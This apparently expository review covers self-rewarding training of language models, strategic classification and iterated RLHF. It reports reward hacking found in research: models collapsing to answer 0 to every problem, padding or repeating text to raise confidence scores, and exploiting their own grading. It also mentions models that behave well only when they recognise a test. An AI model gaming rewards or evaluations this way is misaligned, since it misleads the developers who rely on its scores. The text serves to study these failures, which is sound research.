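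The loss on the other 30% of problems doesn't show up in the reward or the overall accuracy. Before training, 32 attempts at one of these problems would almost certainly have included the right answer. The chance of that falls to 65% after three rounds and 5% after six. By then, a person or a proof checker looking through the attempts would usually find no right answer.

He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes, the model ends up always giving its most frequent initial answer. This fixed point is stable and earns the full reward whether the answer is right or wrong. It is not trustworthy, because the starting model alone determines it.

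Penalizing distance from the original model, instead of from the previous round's model, limits the damage. According to an analysis in *SIMIT* (2026), which applies self-reward to models that process images and text, this penalty still suppresses a correct minority answer, but further updates do not compound the loss. In the example, the odds of the wrong answer would grow by a factor of e only once, and the model would still give the right answer 20% of the time.

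### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues introduced majority-vote training in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). TTRL trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied TTRL to Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with training on the same questions with the true answers. The tests were three sets of mathematics problems, of which AIME is the hardest and MATH-500 the easiest.

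| Test | Before training | Majority vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

The last column is an upper limit, not a fair measure of ability, because that model trained on the test's answer key. Majority vote achieved 67% of the possible gain on MATH-500 but only 26% on AIME. The example would lead us to expect this difference, since a model's majority answer is less often right on hard problems. On AIME, agreement soon reached its maximum, and accuracy levelled off around step 125.

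Other self-rewards also use the model's reasoning. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) favour answers to which the model already assigns a high probability from the early steps of its solution. They trained on a separate set of unlabelled problems, so the test questions were new to the model. Llama-3.2-3B reached 51.2% on MATH-500, close to the 51.8% it reached after training with true answers.

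### How gains turn into losses

In the example, accuracy levels off at 70% and never falls. But Shafayat and colleagues reported in 2025 that real models can improve under majority-vote training and then collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training with true answers on three competition tests. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Nearly every setting they tried eventually led to a decline, and their most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

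The example cannot show such a fall because it treats each problem separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all problems, so training can lead it to give a single answer that wins the vote on every problem. Zhang and colleagues had warned that a model could win a majority vote dishonestly by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed almost exactly this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems, taking the vote over 16 attempts at each problem. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. The paper includes two of its solutions. In one, the model correctly calculates that a mixture needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in the other it correctly derives the top speed of a wheel. Both solutions then end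 with the answer 0 and earn the full reward, because all the attempts agreed.

Some methods reward the model's confidence directly instead of taking a vote, for example by scoring how probable it considered its own words. In experiments by He and colleagues, the model exploited these rewards in different ways. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words favours short answers, and the model's answers became too brief. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word favours predictable text, and the model began to repeat itself. Training with self-certainty, which measures how far the model's word probabilities are from uniform, deteriorated more slowly. It collapsed in every setting Rahman and colleagues tried, however, so its relative stability may depend on the model and the training set-up.

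The size of the training set also matters. He and colleagues trained the model on random subsets of their problems, for 600 steps each. With 32 or 128 problems, the model reached agreement without collapsing, but with 512 or more it always collapsed. They suggest that a model can fit a few problems through small, local changes, while thousands of problems push it towards changing its general behaviour. This would favour using TTRL on small tests, although the resulting answers could still be wrong.

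In the seven models that He and colleagues compared, the share of correct rewards fell below 1% after between 14 and 195 training steps. Models that took longer to reach that point also gained more from training with true answers. He and colleagues recommend this number of steps as an efficient way to choose a model for further training, and say that it requires no true answers. But they define a correct reward as one that matches the reward the true answer would give, so measuring the number of steps seems to require true answers.

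In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only models with extra mathematical training improved under majority vote. Llama-3.2-3B failed at first, but it improved after they had fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning with verified answers, and improved more when they had also trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The models that improved had therefore received outside information before the self-rewarding loop began.

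### Why wrong votes can still help

Real models can exceed the ceiling in the example. As Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, TTRL raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If training only strengthened the majority answer to each problem, the accuracy of the vote could not change.

The proposed explanation is that training on one problem also changes the model's answers to others. Each training step adds up the updates from a batch of problems. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong label therefore does little harm to the model's answers to that problem. Wrong labels do harm mainly when many of them push the model in the same direction.

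When the updates from a batch of B problems are added together, errors in unrelated directions largely cancel, so their sum grows only in proportion to √B. The useful part, on which the updates agree, grows in proportion to B. In a batch of 256, the ratio of the useful part to the errors is therefore 16 times what it is for a single problem.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models by measuring the cosine of the angle between the update from majority vote and the update from true answers. A cosine of 1 means the updates have the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models. They then reversed some of the true rewards. Reversing 20% at random left the direction unchanged, but reversing 20% by length, penalising the longest right answers and rewarding the shortest wrong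 ones, reduced the cosine to 0.29. When they reversed 31% by length, the cosine was negative, meaning the update pointed away from the one that true answers would give.

At the start of a training run with Qwen3-4B-Base, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, its most common answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. A study by He and colleagues found something similar after training a model on 32 problems where its most common answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers used as training labels was right, but accuracy on two competition tests had risen.

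These results show that training can raise the ceiling, though not remove it. In Wilson and colleagues' run, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 23.7 points when rewards were based on majority vote and by 26.2 points when they were based on true answers. With majority-vote rewards, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% with true-answer rewards. Most of the gain from majority vote therefore came from bringing single answers closer to the vote, as in the example. Some of it may have had little to do with the votes, because Qwen models also improve when the rewards are unrelated to correctness.

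The explanation is also compatible with collapse. A habit of answering 0 is an error that all problems share, so larger batches would not cancel it. Even in the first steps of this run, errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The reward exceeded true accuracy by 9 points at the start and 15 at the end, while the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points in the run with true answers. Twenty steps are too few to show whether the errors would eventually have dominated.

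### Keeping minority answers

A developer can try to prevent collapse by paying a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how large it must be. In their scheme, an answer that n of G attempts share earns a bonus of c·log(G/n). Suppose the model has nearly collapsed, so that G − 1 attempts agree and one differs. The majority earns 1 + c·log(G/(G − 1)) and the odd one out earns c·log G. The rare answer comes out ahead if

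c > 1/log(G − 1)

For groups of eight attempts, the threshold is 0.514.

The size of the bonus needed also depends on when it is added. GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Near collapse, with eight attempts per group, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division triples the reward for agreeing. A bonus added after the division isn't scaled up, so it must be about three times as large as one added before to have the same effect.

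Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that half of the initial majorities were wrong. After 200 steps without a bonus, the model had settled on a single answer for 66–79% of the problems they tracked. This share was at most 2% with a bonus of c = 0.6 before the division, and 62–77% with the same bonus after the division.

| | Untrained | Majority vote | Majority vote with bonus |
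|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single attempt | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one right answer in 32 attempts | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy when a separate reward model picks one of 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more right answers available but removed nearly all of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. When a separate model chose among the attempts, the untrained model did best. A developer who expects to have a good verifier later may therefore do better not to train on majority votes, at least on problems where the majority is so often wrong.

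Hwang and Hwang also prove that, when training on a single problem, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their order. It can keep the right answer from disappearing but cannot make it the majority answer. That requires other information, such as a proof checker's verdicts. *JURY-RL* (2026) warns that even with a checker, rewarding the majority answer whenever the checker reaches no verdict punishes exploration and brings back the collapse.

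### Judging answers and posing problems

Voting works only where a program can tell whether two answers are the same, which rules out essays and most advice. Self-Rewarding Language Models, introduced by Yuan and colleagues in 2024, instead grade their own answers according to a written prompt. Meta-Rewarding, a later method, also has the model judge its own judgments, to improve its grading along with its answers. But the same model makes both kinds of judgment, so a mistaken standard, such as a preference for its own style, can affect both.

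He and colleagues tested self-grading on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Finding such an expression takes search, but checking one takes a single calculation. They trained two small Qwen3 models on 4,000 of these puzzles, using each model's own verdict as the reward. At around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, and the share of puzzles that the model actually solved kept rising. A version of the smaller model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. It worked with both grading prompts they tried, whereas the untuned version worked with only one.

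He and colleagues classify this reward as external, alongside compilers and proof checkers. But the model still produces the verdict, and the dip at step 200 shows that training can affect it. The model can check a puzzle answer by redoing the arithmetic, which limits how wrong its verdicts can be.

A model can also write its own problems. In R-Zero, one model poses problems and another solves them, and the majority vote among the solver's answers becomes the label. The model that poses the problems is rewarded most when the solver is about 50% confident, which keeps the problems challenging but also favors problems with unreliable labels. If the solver's confidence were perfectly calibrated, an answer with half of the votes would be right half of the time. As the solver improved, the problems would have to get harder to keep its confidence at 50%, so the labels would not become more reliable.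 The scattered errors that Wilson and colleagues describe might still cancel out, but errors caused by one misconception across a whole family of invented problems would not.

Absolute Zero avoids this by posing programming tasks and running the code to obtain the right result, so its labels don't get worse as the tasks get harder. The choice of tasks can still drift, as it can with other exact checkers. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that models, task generators and evaluators can adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stalls or declines.

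### The gap between solving and checking

Self-reward can help only while a model checks answers better than it produces them. Song and colleagues (2025) called this difference the generation–verification gap. With majority vote, the gap is the vote's accuracy minus that of a single answer, which in the earlier example is 70% − 54% = 16 points. Training closes the gap, and once all attempts agree, the vote is no more accurate than a single answer.

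Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned this idea into equations. Let S be the model's average uncertainty about a single answer and V its uncertainty about the answer it selects from several attempts. Lower values count as greater ability. The gap is G = S − V, and both values fall at a rate that depends on how far G is above a floor g, where progress stops:

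dS/dt = −s(G − g)

dV/dt = −v(G − g)

Here s and v are constants for solving and checking, and s is larger than v. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that G − g shrinks exponentially at the rate s − v. Over the whole of training, S falls by

s/(s − v) · (G₀ − g)

where G₀ is the gap at the start. Suppose G₀ is 1, g is 0.2, s is 0.3 per pass through the data and v is 0.1. Then S falls by 1.2 and V by 0.4, and half of the progress comes in the first 3.5 passes. If checking did not improve at all, S would fall by only 0.8 and stop 0.2 above V, so the model would never solve quite as well as it could already check.

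Sun and colleagues tested the equations by training four small models on answers selected from the models' own output. For Phi-4-mini, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty over ten passes. The model's accuracy on its training problems rose from 30% to 45% for MATH and from 73% to 89% for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

The good fit is little evidence that the answers were right. A model that always answered 0 would be very certain, so by this measure it would count as highly able. The gap in uncertainty also comes partly from the procedure, which discards answers that the model graded low and then selects the one with the least uncertainty per word. The selected answers will therefore nearly always look more certain than a random one. Many processes that slow down over ten rounds also resemble an exponential curve.

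A second experiment is more informative because it changed the quality of the checking. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with answers from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. In three of four cases, the selected answers became more accurate at the start, and the trained model ended up 0.1 to 3.4 points better than with self-improvement alone. In the fourth, Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, the selected answers became less accurate and the trained model ended up 0.8 points worse. The direction of the effect matched the theory in all four cases, but its size did not. The largest gain came from a selection that had improved by only 1 point, while an improvement of 5.9 points produced a gain of 1.2. As the equations predict, it made little difference whether the outside answers were added early, late or evenly throughout training.

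## Optimising against the evaluator

A model that rewards its own answers by majority vote can earn the full reward by answering 0 to every question. A separate evaluator makes this harder, but training then favours whatever raises the evaluator's score, and there may be easier ways to raise it than giving better answers. Schools, banks and search engines face the same problem with the people and websites they assess. Strategic classification is the theory of how well a published rule works after people have adapted to it.

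### Rules that people adapt to

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that predicts applicants' success from the number of books in their parents' home. The prediction works until parents learn about it and buy books that nobody reads. The paper describes this as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may, at a cost, change the features the rule uses. Jury then applies the rule to the changed features and succeeds if the verdict is right for the original ones.

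Suppose the school wants students whose families owned at least 100 books before the rule existed, and every family would buy up to 60 books to get a child admitted. With a cutoff of 100, any family that started with at least 40 books will buy enough to qualify. With a cutoff of 160, only families that started with at least 100 will qualify, so the school admits exactly the students it wanted, but a family that started with 100 has to buy 60 useless books.

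Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently get arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy when the cost of a change is the price of the new features minus the value of the old ones, as with books. On fake-review data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) shows that adaptation can also make an otherwise learnable class of rules impossible to learn from examples, even when the costs are very simple.

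Raising the cutoff works for the school because every family pays the same price per book. Suppose instead that a judge scores an answer with quality q and padding m at q + 0.5m, and that padding takes effort m²/(2k), so a larger k makes padding easier. The best amount of padding maximises 0.5m − m²/(2k), which gives m = 0.5k and adds 0.25k to the score.

| Quality | k | Best padding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
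| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The worse answer scores higher, so no cutoff can accept the better one while rejecting the worse. If the judge gives padding a smaller weight w, padding adds w²k to the score, and the better answer wins when w is below about 0.41. But longer answers may really have been better before anyone optimised for length, in which case lowering the weight loses some information about quality.

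### Gaming and improvement

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when an evaluator can reward effort that makes a student more likely to succeed, such as studying, without rewarding effort that doesn't, such as buying books. In their example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework, and the teacher sees only the test and homework grades.

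Suppose an hour of cheating raises a student's test grade by 3 points, an hour of copying raises the homework grade by 3, and an hour of studying raises both by 2. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade most. If both grades count equally, the student does better to study, because an hour of studying raises the average by 2 points and an hour of cheating or copying raises it by only 1.5.

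If an hour of studying raised each grade by only 1 point, no weights would work. The student could get the same grades from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes left to raise them further. In general, suitable weights exist if the gain from studying as a fraction of the gain from cheating, plus the gain from studying as a fraction of the gain from copying, is at least 1. The sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 in the first case and 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 in the second.

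Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if some grading scheme that never punishes higher grades can induce a given mix of effort, a weighted sum of the grades can too. If no weights work, the teacher therefore needs another assignment rather than a more complex formula. The same reasoning supports using varied tests for an AI system. If honest work passes all of them but each has to be cheated in a different way, honest work takes less effort relative to cheating.

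The teacher also has to know that studying causes learning and cheating doesn't. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, show that designing a rule that rewards improvement requires this kind of causal knowledge. They define a rule's improvement as the average true outcome after people adapt to the rule minus the average before. The rule rewards improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise.

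One example is a software company that prefers applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the preference raises applicants' skill. If contributing doesn't improve skill and skilled people just do more of it, other applicants can add contributions without learning anything. The company's records could look the same in both cases.

Miller and colleagues prove that a general method for finding rules that reward improvement would also reveal the direction of cause and effect between any two directly linked variables. Their proof tests a link by treating the first variable as the outcome and making anything except the second too difficult to change. Under a mild assumption, a rule that rewards improvement then exists only if the second variable affects the first. Observational data alone generally can't show which variable affects the other.

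A judge can still reward improvement by scoring something that doesn't cause quality. For example, a correct final answer doesn't cause sound reasoning, but if the answer is hard to guess, sound reasoning may be the easiest way to reach it.

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) argues that people's reactions to a rule can provide causal knowledge. If a judge starts to reward length, and answers get longer but no better, then length was not a cause of quality. Drawing that conclusion requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judge. It also requires outcomes that nobody can observe until the rule is in use, as *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) points out.

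### Who moves first

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds. At the Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes the best choice given the follower's best response. When Jury leads with a model θ, people's responses produce the data D(θ), and Jury's loss on those data is the performative risk. Jury's equilibrium choice is therefore the performatively optimal model. Ordinary retraining, by contrast, takes the current features as given. If retraining converges, each side is responding as well as it can to the other, so the model is performatively stable but not necessarily optimal.

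In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that between a classifier and the people it classifies, the side that adapts more slowly leads. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can tailor their emails to it, so the filter leads. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change tactics once a week, the spammers lead, because their success depends mostly on how the filter reacts to their new emails and they do best by anticipating that reaction. Ride-sharing drivers have similarly logged off together until the pricing algorithm raised fares.

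Both sides can gain when the people being judged lead. Zrnic and colleagues show this for a linear regression in which people can shift their features by up to a fixed amount, without changing the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose the limit is 2 and the true relationship has strength 1. If the model leads, people shift by the full 2. The model therefore gives the features little weight, so people raise their predictions by only 0.4, and the shift adds 0.4 to the model's loss. If people lead, they shift by only 1, because a larger shift would reduce that weight further. They gain 0.5, and the model's added loss is only 0.25.

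This result depends on the regression having no constant term, because a constant would let the model subtract a shift that everyone makes. The paper also proves that, in a logistic regression where only people with negative outcomes can shift their features, neither side does worse when people lead.

### From people to language models

RLHF maximises a reward minus a KL penalty, which has the same form as Contestant's payoff minus the cost of changing features. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not the language model has the goal of scoring well.

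In a simple case, the KL penalty equals the penalty for padding in the example. Suppose the amount of padding follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and training can only shift its mean by m. The KL divergence is then m²/(2s²), so a penalty of strength λ is λm²/(2s²), which equals m²/(2k) with k = s²/λ. If the model's answers to one prompt vary twice as much in length as its answers to another, the penalty for the same amount of padding is a quarter as large for the first prompt, as it is for the worse answer in the table.

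The analogy is weaker in other respects. A family pays for new books but not for those it already owns, so the deserving applicants have an advantage. The KL penalty instead favours whatever the earlier model did often. It penalises a correct proof that the earlier model wrote one time in a thousand as much as an equally rare trick, so a stronger penalty holds back improvement along with gaming.

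Contestant also considers every possible change and chooses the best. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead studies people who are unsure of the rule or of what causes what. A language model in training learns about the rule only from the rewards for the answers it samples. It may go a long time without finding a trick, but once it finds one, the trick can spread to other prompts because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

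In the original game, the correct classification of people depends on the features they had before they responded to the rule, whereas users of a language model receive the changed answer. Changes in quality therefore matter, and Miller and colleagues' definition of improvement fits this case better. That definition would have to cover the model's behaviour in actual use, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Behaving well only in tests is an easy way to game an evaluation, and adding more questions of the same recognisable kind would not reveal it.

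### When the evaluator learns from the model

In iterated RLHF, developers run RLHF in rounds, and the language model influences the next reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats this as a Stackelberg game with the language model as leader and the reward model as follower.

Let φ*(θ) be the reward model that results from retraining on the answers of language model θ, and let J(θ, φ) be the average reward minus the KL penalty. Training that allowed for the retraining would maximise J(θ, φ*(θ)). A small change in θ affects this in two ways:

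total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The first term measures how the new answers change the score under the current reward model. The second, which the paper calls parameter steering, measures how training on the new answers changes the reward model and therefore the score. Ordinary RLHF uses only the first term.

A model can become better aligned by taking into account its influence over its evaluator. The reason is easiest to see when people rate single answers and the reward model fits their ratings by least squares. If the reward model has a freely adjustable constant, its errors on the current answers average zero after retraining. The average reward then equals the average rating, so maximising the average reward after retraining also maximises the average rating. This doesn't carry over directly to comparisons, which leave the constant undetermined. The model also still learns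 to write long answers if people overrate them.

Ordinary training optimises the reward model's scores, which mix true ratings with errors, so it pushes the language model towards overrated answers. By the time retraining has corrected the scores of those answers, the language model may have shifted to other overrated answers. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse.

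They prove that this loop can settle on a poor result even when every rating is correct. In their simplified case, an answer is a point y, the reward model scores it w·y, and the objective subtracts a penalty of λ‖y‖²/2 for distance from the origin. The best answer for the current reward model is y = w/λ, which points in the same direction as w. Retraining on the rating of that one answer changes the length of w but not its direction, so the first reward model determines the direction of every later answer.

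Suppose the true rating is 10 at the point (2, 2) and falls with distance d from it as 10·e^(−0.3d²). Let λ be 0.2, and let the first reward model point along the first axis. With small training steps from a start near the origin, the loop converges to about (3.2, 0), where the rating is about 2. Even on that axis, an answer at (2, 0) would be rated 3. The reward model also predicts 2 at the end point. This is correct for the only answer in its training data, so that data can't reveal the problem. The fixed point is not trustworthy, because outside ratings determine how far along the axis it lies but not which axis it lies on.

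The paper's simulations show a similar failure. In one, only 3 of an answer's 50 dimensions affected the true rating. The ordinary loop increasingly changed the other 47 to raise its reward, and the true rating fell. In another, which used a small neural network as the reward model, the answers approached the optimum and then drifted away.

### Correcting the influence

Computing the steering term exactly is impractical for a large reward model. Gauthier and colleagues replace it with a simpler correction, which they add to the reward for each answer:

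−c · (r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

Here r is the reward model's score, U the true rating and c the strength of the correction. ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones.

In the padding example, the judge overrates the worse answer by 0.4 and the better one by 0.1. If the judge's two weights are its parameters, the correction subtracts 0.356c from the worse answer's score and 0.053c from the better one's. The better answer then scores higher if c is above about 0.33.

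This informed correction needs the true rating, but a developer who knew the true rating could train on it directly. The paper therefore also tests an estimated correction, which infers the error from the reward model's latest update. If retraining has just lowered a score, the score was probably too high. In the experiment below, the estimate had the same sign as the true error in 93% of cases.

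The experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. For each of 500 prompts, the model wrote eight answers and trained on the one with the highest reward, with or without a correction. The reward model then learned from comparing that answer with one from a frozen copy of the original model. The frozen copy also stood in for human raters, and the answer whose words it assigned a higher probability was preferred. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared how the trained versions answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

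| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed correction against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimated correction against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Informed against estimated correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The informed correction used the frozen copy's preferences on all eight candidates, while ordinary training used them only on the chosen one. This extra outside information may account for much of the informed correction's advantage. The estimated correction is a fairer test, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper reports a one-sided p-value of 0.029 (about 0.057 two-sided), and each version was trained only once.

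The comparisons also leave out the untrained model, so they don't show whether ordinary training made the answers worse or whether either correction made them better than they were before training. Because the frozen copy favoured text that the original model found probable, the corrections may have helped mainly by keeping the model close to its starting point.

The judge was also instructed to punish confident falsehoods, which favours cautious answers. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the version with the informed correction declined to answer, whereas the version with ordinary training correctly answered that none do. All three versions scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

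### Why retraining can also help

Retraining the reward model can also reduce over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a learned reward while true quality falls. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this over four rounds. In each round, a fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters, comparing pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from a language model with 410 million parameters. A reward model about a hundredth the size of the fixed one learned from these comparisons, and the language model then trained against the smaller reward model.

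In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the language model's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200. When the language model restarted from its original version in every round, the true reward in round four stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between learned and true reward narrowed. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained.

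The best results came from restarting the language model each round and training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling their data, although combining reward models worked better when the models were larger. When the language model instead continued from the previous round, it could not recover from over-optimisation, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four.

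The loop Gauthier and colleagues studied has neither of these protections. The language model never restarts, and in the neural-network simulation the reward model trains on only the latest 50 samples, five of which are new in each iteration. The reward model therefore stops training on an exploit ten iterations after the exploit disappears from the answers. When Gauthier and colleagues kept all past samples, ordinary training came close to the true optimum. Keeping 500 samples did not reliably prevent collapse, but enlarging the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely prevented it.

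The two studies therefore agree that old data and a more capable reward model help. Restarting seems to help separately, because Wolf and colleagues saw large improvements with restarts even when they trained each reward model only on the newest comparisons.

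## When an evaluation confirms itself

In Gauthier and colleagues' simplified loop, the reward model ended up correct about the only answer in its training data. The language model's choice of answers had determined which of the reward model's mistakes could be detected.

### Self-confirming evaluation and its neighbours

An evaluation is self-confirming if its good result would not have appeared without the system's own influence on the data or the scoring, and does not appear on a reference evaluation.

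Suppose the mathematics model gains ten points on the original test but only four on problems that no version of the model wrote or graded. The other six points may be self-confirming, or the outside problems may be harder to improve on. If the model also gains about four points on the original test's human-written questions, the extra gain probably comes from the questions that the old version drafted.

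Several better-known problems also produce misleading scores:

| Problem | Example | Difference from self-confirming evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | A model memorises 500 practice problems and fails on new ones. | The model had no influence on the problems. |
| Test contamination | A model trains on a web page that lists a test's questions and answers. | The test influenced the model, not the other way round. |
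| Reward hacking | A sorting program returns an empty list and passes tests that check only for ascending order. | People outside the loop may have written the tests. |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | A forecast of a bank run leads depositors to withdraw their money. | The forecast really does come true. |

These problems can overlap. If the model that wrote the sorting program also wrote the tests, the program's perfect score is an example of both reward hacking and self-confirming evaluation. The bank forecast becomes a self-confirming evaluation when someone treats its accuracy as evidence that the forecaster can recognise weak banks. A reference evaluation would use banks whose depositors never saw the forecasts.

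### Beliefs that nobody tests

Game theory has a similar concept. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes games in which each player responds as well as possible to what they believe the others will do. The players' beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game but may be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes, so repeating the game never reveals any errors.

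*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to decide who may receive ECMO, which uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital excludes patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, which may include people who have had a stem-cell transplant. The excluded patients' survival may then get worse because they never receive the treatment. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't notice. A belief that was true when the hospital adopted the model can become false without any observation contradicting it.

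Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, find that the same kind of false belief underlies the problem Lucas identified in economics. Data gathered under one policy can be a poor guide to the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. An improvement loop has this problem whenever a developer uses data from the current model to predict how a very different one would perform.

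### Accuracy and influence in the same data

The argument against relying on a score from inside the loop has two premises:

1. The score depends only on data that the system has influenced.
2. A system that predicts well and a system that makes its predictions come true can produce the same data.

If both premises hold, the two systems get the same score, and nobody can tell them apart from the score alone.

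At its stable point, for example, the code-review tool predicts 12 minutes, and reviews take 12 minutes on average. Engineers might need 12 minutes whatever the tool predicts. They might need 6 minutes plus half of the predicted time, as in the original example. Or they might stretch or shorten each review to match the prediction. The average error is zero in all three cases, but only engineers in the first case would still take 12 minutes if they stopped seeing the predictions.

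Even when a single prediction comes true, it can be unclear whether the prediction changed the outcome. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, and the patient dies. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls the prediction transformative if it changed the outcome, and operative if it changed only how the outcome came about. The record is the same whether the patient would have survived with treatment or died anyway.

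The argument applies only to the score alone. A developer who also knows how the predictions varied can sometimes measure their influence.

### What kinds of variation reveal influence

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when records of features, predictions and outcomes are enough to recover

M(x, ŷ) = the average outcome for a case with features x if the developer sets its prediction to ŷ

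Knowing M would let a developer work out how a new model's predictions would change outcomes before deploying it.

Let x be the length of a piece of code in hundreds of lines, and suppose reviews take 3x + 0.5ŷ minutes on average. If the tool always predicts ŷ = 6x, reviews take 3x + 3x = 6x minutes, so every prediction is right on average. But any formula ax + bŷ with a + 6b = 6 fits these records equally well, including 6x, where the prediction has no influence, and ŷ, where the prediction alone determines the average time. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, in general, if the features fully determine the predictions, we can't identify M from the records without further assumptions.

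The most direct solution is to vary the predictions at random. Suppose the tool randomly adds or subtracts two minutes, so that for 200 lines of code it predicts either 10 or 14 minutes. Reviews take 11 minutes on average after the lower prediction and 13 after the higher one. Since chance alone decided which reviews got the higher prediction, the four-minute increase in the prediction must have caused the two extra minutes of work, which gives b = 0.5. This result covers only predictions that the random rule could have made, so it doesn't show how engineers would react to a prediction of 40 minutes.

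Rounding can also separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of code length. If the tool rounds its predictions to the nearest ten minutes, code just under 250 lines gets a prediction of 10 minutes and code just over 250 lines gets 20. The code is almost the same, but the average review time jumps by five minutes. The developer has to assume that length itself has a smooth effect. To apply the result far from the jump, the developer also has to assume that the effects of length and prediction are additive.

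A developer can also use predictions that are more complex than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the tool predicts 6x + x² minutes, length itself affects review time only linearly, and reviews take 6x + 0.5x² minutes. The x² term in review time can come only from the predictions, and its coefficient is half the one in the predictions, so b is again 0.5. However, if longer code took disproportionately long to review for other reasons, the developer would mistake that effect for the predictions' influence.

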